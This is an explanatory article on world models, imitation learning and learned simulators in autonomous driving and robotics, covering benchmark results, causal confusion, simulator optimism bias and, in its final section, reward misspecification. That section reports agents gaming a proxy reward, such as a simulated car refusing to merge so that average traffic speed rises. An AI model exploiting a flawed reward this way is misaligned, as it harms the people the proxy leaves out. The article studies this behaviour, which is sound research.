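| SafeDrive | Scores paths from the present scene | 99.0 | 90.1 |
| SafeDrive | Adds predicted futures, no new safety scoring | 98.8 | 90.3 |
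| SafeDrive | Scores those futures for safety | 99.2 | 90.9 |
| SafeDrive | Scores each road user at each moment | 99.5 | 91.6 |

Better prediction seems to help only if the part of the system that chooses actions uses it properly. In WoTE, better prediction and a new way of choosing actions contributed about equally to the improvement. In SafeDrive, prediction alone did not reduce collisions, but they fell once the planner scored the predicted futures for safety.

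SafeDrive's most detailed score for path $j$ multiplies the estimated chances of avoiding each road user $i$ at each future moment $h$:

$$P^{j} = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{h=1}^{H} p^{i,j}(h)$$

With ten road users and eight moments, there are 80 factors. If 79 of them are 1 and one is 0.5, the product is 0.5, so one dangerous moment with one cyclist can rule out the path. The average would be about 0.99, so the danger would barely change the score.

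WoTE also tests the objective directly, by keeping the predictions the same and changing only the weights for ranking paths. Ranking by resemblance to human driving gave a collision score of 97.9, while ranking by the simulator's criteria, which include collisions, gave 96.5. Using both gave 98.0. Presumably the network estimated those criteria less reliably than it estimated what a human driver would do.

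SafeDrive's final version had 61 collisions in 12,146 test cases, or 0.5%. Since each case lasts four seconds, that is one collision for every 13 minutes of driving. This rate is a poor guide to safety on ordinary streets, because the benchmark deliberately selects difficult moments and the other road users can't react to the car. SafeDrive succeeded on 42% of the closed-loop CARLA routes. WoTE's gain was also smaller on these routes. It succeeded on 31.4% of them, compared with 30.0% for the planner it builds on, a difference of three routes out of 220.

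### Two architectures on one small car

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested both kinds of system on the same small vehicle, using an indoor track and a simulated copy of it. The end-to-end system was trained on 50 laps in one room and steered from camera images. The modular system found obstacles with a laser-type depth sensor and planned a path around them. A run failed if the vehicle hit an obstacle or left the road.

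| Test | End-to-end failures | Modular failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hard course, simulation | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 |
| Hard course, real | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, simulation | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| New room, real | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, simulation overestimated one system's performance and underestimated the other's. In the new room, the unfamiliar background probably confused the camera-based system, but it didn't affect the depth sensor. The systems differed in sensors as well as architecture, so the result can't show which architecture generalizes better.

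The researchers then ran the modular planner on the real vehicle using the obstacles' true positions from a motion-capture system, and all eight runs succeeded. Only perception had changed, so the result suggests that a better world model improves safety, though the sample is small. All four failures occurred in runs with ordinary perception, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time if perception made no difference. The same test can't be run on the end-to-end system, which has no place to insert an obstacle's position.

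### What the companies say they build

Waymo wrote in December 2025 that the parts of its one large model exchange learned arrays of numbers, and that planning errors can pass back through all of them during training. The model also produces explicit objects and road layouts, and a separate layer on the car checks its proposed paths. Tesla describes a single network that turns camera images and other inputs into control commands. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, argued in October 2025 that the interfaces between modules are badly defined. In his example, a planner needs to know that some chickens want to cross the road while some geese are content to stay where they are. Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, also describes a single trained driving system, which works without detailed maps and can be adapted to different vehicles.

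All three companies now train perception and planning together to some extent, so the labels "modular" and "end-to-end" describe their differences poorly. The checks around the network and the explicit outputs those checks can use may matter more.

Public crash figures can't show which design is safer. Waymo's low injury rate comes from driverless cars with cameras, radar and laser scanners in areas the company has mapped. Most Tesla mileage comes from customers' cars, which rely on cameras, drive on many more kinds of road, and have a driver who is supposed to intervene. Suppose a supervised car's software would crash every 100,000 miles on its own, and the driver prevents 95% of those crashes. The car would crash once every two million miles, which looks better than a driverless system that crashes every million miles, even though the driverless software is ten times safer. American rules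 also require less reporting for supervised systems, and Tesla has withheld many crash descriptions as confidential. Wayve has far less public mileage. Isolating the effect of the architecture would require testing both designs on the same cars and streets, with the same sensors and supervision.

### Rules around a learned driver

A hybrid lets a learned system propose a path and uses explicit rules to reject or correct it. The attraction is that engineers can read and test the rules even if they can't follow how the network reached its proposal. The best-known set is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, published in 2017. RSS defines safe distances, right of way, and caution where visibility is poor. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

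$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is the most it might accelerate before it responds. The rear car then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, and the front car brakes at $b_f$ at most. Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second, the response time is half a second, $a$ is 2, $b_r$ is 4 and $b_f$ is 8, all in meters per second squared. The safe distance is about 40 meters. If the gap falls below that, the car has to brake, whatever its learned planner prefers.

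This is a proof, within the model's assumptions, that nobody collides if every road user follows the rules, and that a car following them never causes a collision. Critics mostly attack the assumptions. Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast argued in 2019 that hills, curves, worn tires and slippery surfaces change how hard a car can brake. If ice cuts the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the required gap grows from 40 to 59 meters, so a car that still leaves 40 meters is too close. A car that assumed the worst everywhere would avoid this, but it might leave such large gaps that it could hardly merge into heavy traffic. Choosing the numbers means deciding how much risk to accept to let the car make progress, so RSS moves part of the objective into the rules.

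The other common criticism is that RSS's central guarantee is about blame rather than whether anyone gets hurt, which is what safety ordinarily means. A car can satisfy RSS and still hit someone whose behavior fell outside what the rules treat as reasonable. RSS does, however, require a car to avoid a crash that others cause if it can do so without causing another.

A rule layer also needs accurate obstacle positions. On the small indoor vehicle, rules that used the same faulty positions as the planner would have allowed the same collisions. Independent perception, such as that of the Volvo braking system that Uber had disabled, helps with this problem. For this reason, Mobileye builds one perception system from cameras and another from radar and laser scanners. If each misses one hazard in 1,000 and the misses are unrelated, both will miss one in a million. But if one system also misses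 a tenth of the hazards that the other misses, perhaps in heavy rain, both will miss one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

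## Imitation learners that see more and drive worse

Many of the driving networks described so far learned by imitation. The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioral cloning, in which engineers record what an expert observed and did at each moment, then train a network to predict the action from the observation.

An extra input usually makes this prediction task easier, but it can also make the network a worse driver. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains why.

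### The brake light

In one example, a network learns to drive from images that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A second network learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both match the recordings well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why training favors the light. Suppose the video has ten frames per second, the driver brakes for two seconds in every 20, and the light shows what her foot was doing one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is right on 198 of every 200 frames, or 99%. The rule "brake if someone is in the way" depends on recognizing people in images, which the network might get right on 97% of frames.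 The light therefore fits the recordings better. It also fits better on recordings that the engineers hold back for testing, because the driver's foot controlled the light there too.

Once the network drives, its own braking controls the light. The light is off when the car sets out, so the car never brakes and the light stays off. The car will hit the first person who steps in front of it. The rule's few errors fell on exactly the frames where the driver changed what she was doing. The other rule made three times as many errors, but if those errors were scattered, it would have braked within a frame or two.

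A network could use both inputs and learn from the road when to start braking. But once it copies the light, it is wrong on only 1% of the frames, so training does little to make it use the road.

The brake light comes on when the driver brakes, and because people brake for seconds at a time, the driver is probably still braking a moment later. The light therefore predicts braking without causing it. A network can learn $p(A \mid X)$, the probability that the driver takes action $A$ when observing $X$, from recordings. To choose its own actions, it needs $p(A \mid do(X))$, the probability of $A$ if someone sets the observation to $X$ from outside. For example, if a mechanic switches the light on by hand, the driver doesn't brake. De Haan and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a learner can predict the expert's response to every such intervention only if it has identified the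 true causes of the expert's actions.

### The same demonstrations with one more input

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: driving a weak car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. They gave one network the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games was a symbol drawn on the screen. A second network of the same design learned from the same demonstrations without that input. Both predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. The network with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other or never caught up. In Pong, it predicted the expert's moves better than the other network but played worse.

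The paper also reprints results from an earlier experiment with networks that drove in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network. The collision counts varied so much that they would be weak evidence alone, but they are consistent with the results from the other tasks.

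As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network on random subsets of its inputs, so that it could act with any combination of them. They then used one of two methods to choose which inputs to keep. In the first, the network performed the task with one subset at a time, and a regression on the total rewards estimated how much each input helped. In the second, they asked the expert what to do in situations where the network's actions differed most between subsets. On the hill and hopping tasks, the first method identified the true causes within tens of trial runs.

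Both versions need information that the recordings don't contain. When the researchers tried to identify the causes from recordings of the hill task alone, the standard statistical test implied that none of the inputs was a cause. The remedy also requires inputs in which causes and distractions are already separate. Asking the expert didn't work on the Atari games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues had added the misleading input themselves, in simplified environments. Engineers working with ordinary video don't know in advance which part will mislead the network.

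### Driving without cameras

In real driving data, the car's own speed can mislead a network much as the brake light does, because a moving car usually keeps moving. This helps explain how Ego-MLP, a small network with no view of the road, could match leading planners in open-loop tests on nuScenes, a standard set of recorded drives. The network received only the car's velocity, acceleration, heading and a command such as "turn left". Li, Yu and colleagues report the tests in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024).

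| System | Input | Distance from human path | Collisions | Curb crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | Own motion | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | Cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD | Cameras | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| Keep going straight | Own motion | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

The systems tie partly because 73.9% of the data is straight driving, and partly because the test is open-loop, meaning a human driver watching the road set the car's speed at every moment. If the driver has seen a red light, the car is already slowing down, and a network can continue that motion without detecting the light, so a good score on this test is no evidence that a system can see.

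The curb column, which Li and colleagues added, separates the systems better. It also shows that UniAD's final step, which pushes the path away from other road users, raised curb crossings from 1.7% to 7.8% while lowering collisions from 0.62% to 0.51%. Perception mattered more in turns, where teaching a simple camera-based planner to map the road cut its collisions from 2.25% to 0.78%. Its overall collision rate still rose, because turns are only about 13% of the test.

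The tie alone doesn't show that UniAD and VAD don't use their cameras, since they might use them and gain nothing on such easy roads. Tests by Li and colleagues show that VAD planned mostly from its own speed. When they blanked its camera images, its object detection failed completely, but its average distance from the human path only grew from 0.37 to 0.46 meters, and its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%. When they left the images alone and gave VAD a speed reading 50% too high, the distance grew to 3.20 meters and the collision rate to 3.08%.

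A newer model shows the same weakness in closed-loop tests. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) covers Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. In 24 reconstructed scenes where the car ahead stopped and the model had to brake, it slowed a little but hit the stopped car in 13. The model probably detected the stopped cars, because in matched simulated scenes a linear readout of its internal activity could tell almost perfectly whether an obstacle was there. Deleting the self-driving car's own recent motion from the input changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

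Cercola and colleagues then added an exact stopping limit while the network generated its path, without changing the network's weights. The car stopped in time in all 24 scenes. So the model could represent the hazard and produce a safe stop, but the hazard had too little influence on the plan. They did not trace this weak influence to the model's training. Recorded driving is a plausible cause, because human drivers usually brake early enough that the recordings hardly ever show a car still heading at speed toward a stopped one.

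### An expert that knows too much

Imitation can also go wrong because the expert knows more than the learner. In simulators, engineers often train a student that sees through cameras to copy an expert program that has exact knowledge of the scene. If the expert brakes for a child hidden behind a van, the child doesn't appear in the student's recording, so the car seems to be braking for the van. If the expert turns through a narrow gap because it knows every oncoming car's exact speed, the student learns to take narrow gaps when it can only roughly estimate those speeds.

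*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) narrowed this gap by restricting PDM-Lite, the rule-based program that had the fewest collisions in the CaRL comparison. The modified expert ignores road users outside the student's camera view, allowing for weather and darkness, and responds only to traffic lights that the cameras could show. It brakes near visible hazards even when exact speeds imply no collision. It also drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming cars as larger than they are when it turns across traffic.

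The same student network learned from the same amount of driving by each expert. With the new expert, the student's Driving Score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on the 36 long routes of the CaRL comparison and from 83.6 to 84.9 on the 220 short CARLA routes. Infractions generally fell too. The two experts' own scores were nearly the same (both 73 on the long routes), so the student's gain didn't come from copying a higher-scoring driver. Some of it may have come from caution, though, because the new expert slows down and leaves more room as well as knowing less.

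The student still steered too readily toward the next navigation point, sometimes into an obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues raised its long-route score to 40.7 by changing how the network processes that point. Adding the previous and following points raised the score to 42.1, so in this case more information helped slightly. Even their final student, with more data and sensors, scored only 4 on a distance-adjusted scale in a town it hadn't trained in, where PDM-Lite scored 58.5. They attribute the remaining gap between student and expert largely to behavioral cloning itself.

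### The same input under different training

None of this contradicts Good's theorem, which concerns an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility. A cloned network is instead trained to minimize prediction errors on recordings, and the extra input often reduced those errors, as in Pong. The harm came from using the predictions to drive, which changed the relationship between the inputs and the right action. The problem is how the network learned, so the same input should be useful if training exposes the network to the results of its own actions.

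*DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test, comparing planners trained with and without the car's own motion as an input. Some planners learned to copy recorded human driving. Another learned by driving through replays of recorded scenes, with a reward for staying close to the human driver's position and speed. If it left the road, hit something or strayed too far from the human's driving, the attempt ended with a penalty. The table gives the planners' closed-loop scores on nuPlan, which combine collisions with progress, comfort and other measures.

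| Network | Training | Without own motion | With own motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveMLP | Cloning | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| Transformer | Cloning | 61.25 | 54.76 |
| DriveMLP | Driving in replays | 78.79 | 90.38 |

The drop for the small cloned network could easily be due to chance. The transformer's drop is larger, and Canevaro and colleagues note that Diffusion Planner also lost about ten points when its developers added such inputs. With closed-loop training, the same information raised the score by almost 12 points.

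### More data or more practice

More recordings don't reliably solve the problem. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that open-loop results kept improving with more data, while the distance driven between failures in a simulator leveled off at around one kilometer after 256 hours of recordings. In *Lao Siji* (2026), longer imitation training gave the lowest open-loop error among comparable versions but added the most runs that scored zero through the car's own fault. But *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that closed-loop failures fell steadily as researchers used more computing power for training. Scale can therefore make an imitator fail less often, though that result doesn't show that the imitator stops relying on the wrong inputs.

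In one case, more data provably can't help. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, consider a robot whose main model proposes an action $b$, which a human operator overrides with $h$. A small network learns the correction $h - b$, which the robot will later add to the main model's proposals. If the small network receives $b$ as an input, it can output $f - b$, where $f$ is its own guess at the operator's whole action. The robot then does

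$$b + (f - b) = f$$

and the main model's proposal cancels out. Guo and colleagues proved that, for any training set, learning the correction this way is equivalent to learning the whole task from scratch, which a small network can't do from a handful of corrections. Their solution is to withhold $b$. Withholding an input doesn't always work, however. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone's network had been copying its last velocity command, and when the researchers removed that input, it relied on the measured velocity instead.

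Letting the learner practice works better. On the hopping task, De Haan and colleagues found that a method comparing the learner's own attempts with the expert's did about equally well with and without the misleading input, though it needed about 1,500 attempts. In simulated traffic that reacts to the car, DriveMLP scored 32 after cloning and 87 after driving in replays. Making the network almost 80 times larger did little to close that gap.

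Closed-loop training doesn't prevent every crash. DriveMLP still sometimes brakes late or hits other cars from the side. The final *Lao Siji* program also crashed, though it had practiced correcting its own driving. In 31 of the 35 collisions where the researchers could compare its timing with the human driver's, it was ahead, typically by two seconds. Rules about pace in its training and control software may have contributed.

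A further obstacle is the amount of simulated driving needed for reinforcement learning in situations the car reaches by itself. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that this amount is large and that most later-stage training of end-to-end driving models still uses recorded situations. One way to supply the simulated driving is with a simulator learned from data. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions after training a driving program in such a simulator, although the tests also took place in simulation.

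## Learned simulators and the agents that plan with them

An agent can practice in a learned simulator like Xiaomi's, and it can also run one before each action to see what would probably happen. WoTE and SafeDrive, the driving planners that score predicted futures, work this way. Researchers can swap one simulator for another without changing the rest of the agent, so these agents are well suited to testing whether a better world model improves behavior.

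### Planning by simulation

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full mug across a desk, past an open laptop. The arm's software proposes several movements, such as going straight over the laptop or around it. The simulator predicts the next three seconds for each, and a scoring function that expresses the arm's objective rates the predicted outcomes. The arm carries out the first half second of the highest-rated plan, observes the desk again, and repeats. Because each round starts from a fresh observation, prediction errors build up over three seconds at most, not over the whole task.

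As with the car at the pedestrian crossing, a better simulator helps only if a wrong prediction caused the problem. It won't protect the laptop from a spill if the software never generates a route around it or if the scoring function doesn't penalize spills.

### How small errors add up

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how far a simulator can misjudge a policy, meaning a fixed way of choosing actions. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much. Suppose also that at every step the simulator's prediction is off by at most $e$ in total variation, which is the share of probability it puts on the wrong outcomes. If $V$ is the policy's true value and $\hat{V}$ its value in the simulator, then

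$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. If $e = 0.001$, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001/0.0001, or 9.9. So if a simulator misplaces a thousandth of the probability at each step, its estimate of a policy's value can be off by almost a tenth of the maximum. The denominator is squared because roughly 100 steps matter, and a wrong transition at any of them can change the value by up to 100.

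Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the lemma overcounts errors, because it lets a prediction go wrong again after it has already gone wrong. Their exact bound for the same numbers is 9.0. The difference matters more for worse simulators. At $e = 0.01$, the old bound is 99, which guarantees almost nothing, and the new one is about 50.

They use a pair of tiny worlds to prove that no smaller bound is possible. In one, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, the agent has a probability $e$ at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no exit. Suppose the second world is real, the first is the simulator, and $e$ is 0.001. The simulator then leaves out a fatal accident that happens on average once in 1,000 steps, or once every 100 seconds for a robot that takes ten steps a second.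 The lemma therefore guarantees little about rare hazards unless the simulator's error is well below the rate at which they occur.

The lemma also concerns a policy chosen in advance. An agent that uses the simulator to choose its policy can overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one. Lobel and Parr's bound on its loss is therefore twice as large, or about 18 out of 100.

### Why a planner finds the errors

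The lemma requires the error to stay below $e$ everywhere, but developers usually measure the average error over recorded data. A planner picks the plan that scores highest rather than a typical one, and a plan can score highest because it is good or because the simulator is wrong about it.

If 100 plans are all worth exactly 50 and a simulator's estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 5, the highest estimate will average about 62.5. With 10,000 plans it will average about 69, so a more thorough search makes the planner more overconfident. This is harmless while the plans are equally good. But if one of the 100 is a shortcut across a wet floor that the simulator wrongly treats as dry, a robot that looks for the fastest plan would take it every time, while a robot choosing at random would take it about once in 100 runs.

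Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose using this tendency to repair the simulator. They train a second program that is rewarded for the simulator's prediction errors, so it seeks out situations where the simulator is wrong, and what happens there becomes new training data. In their test, each simulator learned from a million steps in a standard physics program that stood in for the real world, and a new policy then trained only inside the learned simulator. With ordinary data collection, the policy failed at three of four control tasks, such as swinging a pole upright. With the error-seeking program, it came close to the best possible reward on all four.

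The new policies had the same objective and training method in both cases, so the difference in results came from the simulator. It may not have been more accurate on average, which is the usual measure. In a related test on a pendulum, the method raised the average prediction error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error from 0.178 to 0.081 where the physics changes abruptly.

### Accurate predictions and good decisions

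Developers normally train a simulator to predict recorded data and then use it to earn reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) called the gap between these goals "objective mismatch". They compared 1,000 learned models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. On data covering the full range of situations, models that predicted better did not clearly tend to earn more reward. Prediction accuracy and reward were more closely related on recordings of expert runs, so accuracy seems to have mattered mainly in situations a good controller would reach.

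They also took a pole-balancing model whose controller earned a reward of 176. They adjusted the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the controller fail without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on held-out data rose slightly. They were deliberately searching for such a model, so the result shows only that such models exist. But in a survey of later work, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report that predictive accuracy often fails to track the quality of an agent's actions.

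As one remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave training errors more weight near the best path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path beforehand. Performance also fell when the training data lay too close to that path, because the controller sometimes strayed from it and the model couldn't predict what would happen next. This is a serious weakness for safety, since a robot most needs good predictions just after something has gone wrong.

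A different target is value equivalence. A simulator is value equivalent to the real world if every policy of interest earns the same total reward in both, however different the predicted scenes look. Dann and colleagues use an approximate version, in which the two totals differ by at most $\epsilon$:

$$|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M})| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ in } \Pi$$

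Here $M$ is the real world, $\hat{M}$ is the simulator and $\Pi$ is the set of policies. In their example, a television in the background shows static. A network trained to predict every pixel may use much of its capacity on the static, but a simulator that leaves it out can still be perfect by this standard. They warn against matching only the value of the best policy, because the simulator could then be very wrong about every other action.

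*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers predicting a plan's final score directly, without a simulation. If a simulator is off by 1% per step over 20 steps, and the scoring adds 2%, the error bound is 22%. A direct predictor has a better guarantee whenever its error is below 22%.

But both alternatives depend on the reward. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward only for speed, and cyclists always swerve around it without slowing it down. A value-equivalent simulator can then leave the cyclists out. If the developers later add a penalty for forcing cyclists to swerve, the simulator can't predict when the robot will incur it. A simulator that reproduces the whole scene takes more data and computing power, but it also works with objectives nobody had in mind during training, including that of a separate check that vetoes dangerous actions.

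### Different simulators in the same agent

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, come close to the experiment that this question needs, except that they measure success. They plugged a range of simulators, mostly video generators, into the same planning procedure and tested the resulting agents in four kinds of virtual environment:

- In active recognition, the agent moves around a building to identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle.
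- In image-goal navigation, it has to find the spot that matches a given picture.
- In embodied question answering, it explores a home and answers questions about it.
- In robotic manipulation, it controls an arm that grasps and places objects.

In the runs below, a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, proposed several plans. An interface translated each plan into an input the simulator accepts, such as a text description, a camera path or motor commands. The simulator produced the views the agent would see under each plan, and the agent carried out the plan with the best predicted result. The researchers also tuned some of the simulators on recordings of actions and the views that followed. The table gives success rates.

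| Simulator | Parameters | Recognition | Navigation | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.3% | 35.4% | 44.5% |
| SVD | 1.5 billion | 57.7% | 40.3% | 44.0% |
| SVD, tuned | 1.5 billion | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Wan2.1 | 14 billion | 58.3% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| Wan2.1, tuned | 14 billion | 62.6% | 45.1% | – |
| Wan2.2 | 14 billion active | 59.5% | 43.1% | – |
| Runway Gen4 | Undisclosed | 64.8% | – | – |

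Every simulator improved recognition and navigation. For manipulation, the untuned simulators didn't help, and the best tuned one raised the success rate by two percentage points, or about four more successes in 200 runs. Predicting a changing view is evidently easier than predicting contact and friction.

Visual quality predicted success poorly. Untuned Wan2.1 makes attractive clips, but it helped navigation slightly less than the much smaller SVD. Success rose more consistently with "controllability", which the researchers measured by how closely the predicted view after an action matched the real one. This is a form of accuracy, but it covers only the effects of the agent's own actions.

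Tuning a video generator on action recordings usually helped more than using a larger one. On the recognition task, tuned SVD beat untuned Wan2.2, and SVD's score rose from 56.8% to 61.0% when the tuning examples increased from 400 to 80,000. The exception was Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that had the best recognition score without any tuning. A good enough video generator may therefore partly make up for missing action data.

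More simulation also helped, with tuned SVD's recognition success rising from 53.4% to 61.0% as the average number of simulated futures per episode rose from 3 to 11. More search might have lowered success if the planner had been exploiting the simulator's errors. It probably avoided this because it chose among a handful of sensible proposals instead of searching thousands of plans.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between appearance and usefulness in 14 simulators of a two-armed robot. A score combining 16 measures of video quality had a correlation of 0.825 with people's ratings, but only 0.360 with success when the simulators' predictions were turned into robot actions. The second figure comes from only six simulators and two tasks, so the true relationship could be strong or even negative. None of the six succeeded on more than 20% of attempts at the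 first task or 35% at the second, while an ordinary robot policy succeeded on 77% and 66%.

### An exact simulator that agents hardly used

In *World-in-World*, the planning procedure determined when to simulate. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026) instead let nine vision-language models choose whether and when to use a simulator. In the tasks that involved acting, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

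Six of the nine models did worse on average when they could use the simulator, one did equally well, and two improved slightly. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 40% to 36% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 35% to 27%, while GPT-5's rose from 47% to 48%. GPT-5 used the simulator in about a fifth of cases and Maverick in nearly all. When Qian and colleagues required models to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every task.

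Under Good's theorem, free, accurate information can't hurt an ideal planner, but these agents were far from ideal. Many got stuck planning repeatedly without moving. They also tended to simulate one favored action for confirmation, whereas the procedure in *World-in-World* compares several. Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often, although agents may have made more calls when a task was hard.

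Newer agents may well do better. Only GPT-5, the most recent of the nine (released in August 2025), and GPT-5-mini gained anything on average. GPT-5's largest gain was in a game where the agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole. Its success rate there rose from 77% to 89%.

### Whether simulators reproduce failures

A simulator can be right most of the time and still be useless for judging safety. If a robot drops what it is carrying on 2% of runs, a simulator that always predicts success is right 98% of the time and never predicts a drop. Training encourages this error, because developers of robot datasets mostly keep successful demonstrations. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call the error optimism bias in *MiraBench*. They gave simulators actions that should fail, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early, and found that false successes were common across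 current systems. In *WorldArena*, two simulators used to test robot policies likewise gave higher success rates than the physics program used as the standard.

Wrongly predicting success is a particularly bad error in a simulator used for planning. If the simulator predicts that a weak grip will work as well as a firm one, the planner will choose the weak grip when it is faster. Wrongly predicting failure would instead make the robot too cautious.

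In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined failures in more detail by running the same robot policies in seven learned simulators and a reference environment. They compared how often each kind of failure occurred and at what stage of the task. They also ran the reference environment twice to see how much results varied by chance. The table covers 20 two-armed tasks, with a physics program as the reference.

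| Comparison with the reference | Seven simulators | Reference run again |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of policies' success rates | −0.31 to 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of policies' failures at each stage | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 16 to 34 points | 6 points |

Even the simulator that best ranked the policies by success could barely show where each one fails. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed 66% of the time while grasping the small block and 16% while placing a block. In one simulator, those figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer relying on it would try to improve placing instead of grasping.

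For the test most relevant to safety, the researchers picked 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a small change to an object's position, angle or size made a policy much less reliable. The simulators understated the drop in reliability in 400 of 420 comparisons. For example, turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to zero, but four simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. Because the researchers had picked large drops, any imperfect simulator would tend to understate them, so the count doesn't prove a general bias toward optimism. But a developer who relied on these simulators would have missed most of the danger in the scenes where it was greatest.

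Even this benchmark counts failed tasks, not injuries or damage, and none of the other experiments on robots and language agents in this section measured harm. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) express the field's usual standard in *World Model for Robot Learning*, writing that predictions matter only so far as they are useful for action. By that standard, a robot that pushes a person's hand aside to reach a cup may count as a success. The driving studies are more informative because they report collisions separately. The tests of WoTE and SafeDrive showed that adding predictions doesn't always reduce collisions.

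## More capable agents with a flawed reward

A proxy reward is a measurable stand-in for what designers want. If engineers reward a robot only for reaching a cup, their proxy reward leaves out the person whose hand is in the way. A more capable robot will reach the cup more often, but it may be more or less likely to hurt the person. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied this problem in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They gave agents flawed rewards, made the agents more capable in four ways, and tracked both the proxy reward and a "true" reward that stood for what the designers wanted. Their agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error, far simpler than today's language models.

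### A car that won't merge

All the tasks ran in simulation. The agents controlled some of the cars in highway traffic, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, dosed insulin for a diabetic patient, or flew a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*.

In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. It receives the positions and speeds of nearby cars and sets its own acceleration. The proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars, and the true reward is higher when the average commute is shorter. Faster traffic seems likely to increase both. Smaller networks merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, because highway traffic moves faster when nobody joins it.

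An agent rewarded for average speed can predict traffic correctly and still get a higher reward by keeping a car waiting on the ramp. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten cars have to cover three kilometers in a ten-minute simulation. If the tenth car merges, they all drive at 25 meters per second and each trip takes 120 seconds. If it waits on the ramp, the other nine drive at 30 meters per second, and the average speed rises to 27. Those nine trips take 100 seconds each, but the tenth car is still waiting when the simulation ends at 600 seconds, so the average time rises to 150 seconds.

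### Better observation and other kinds of capability

Only one of the four changes improved the agent's picture of the world. In the epidemic task, where the agent sees test results but not the true number of infections, the researchers raised the share of people tested at random. The other three changes gave agents finer control, longer training or larger networks.

| What improved | Task | Proxy reward | True reward |
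|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Epidemic | About the same | Slightly lower |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | About the same | Lower |
| Training time | *Riverraid* | Higher | Rose, then fell |
| Network size | Traffic, epidemic, insulin | Higher | Lower |

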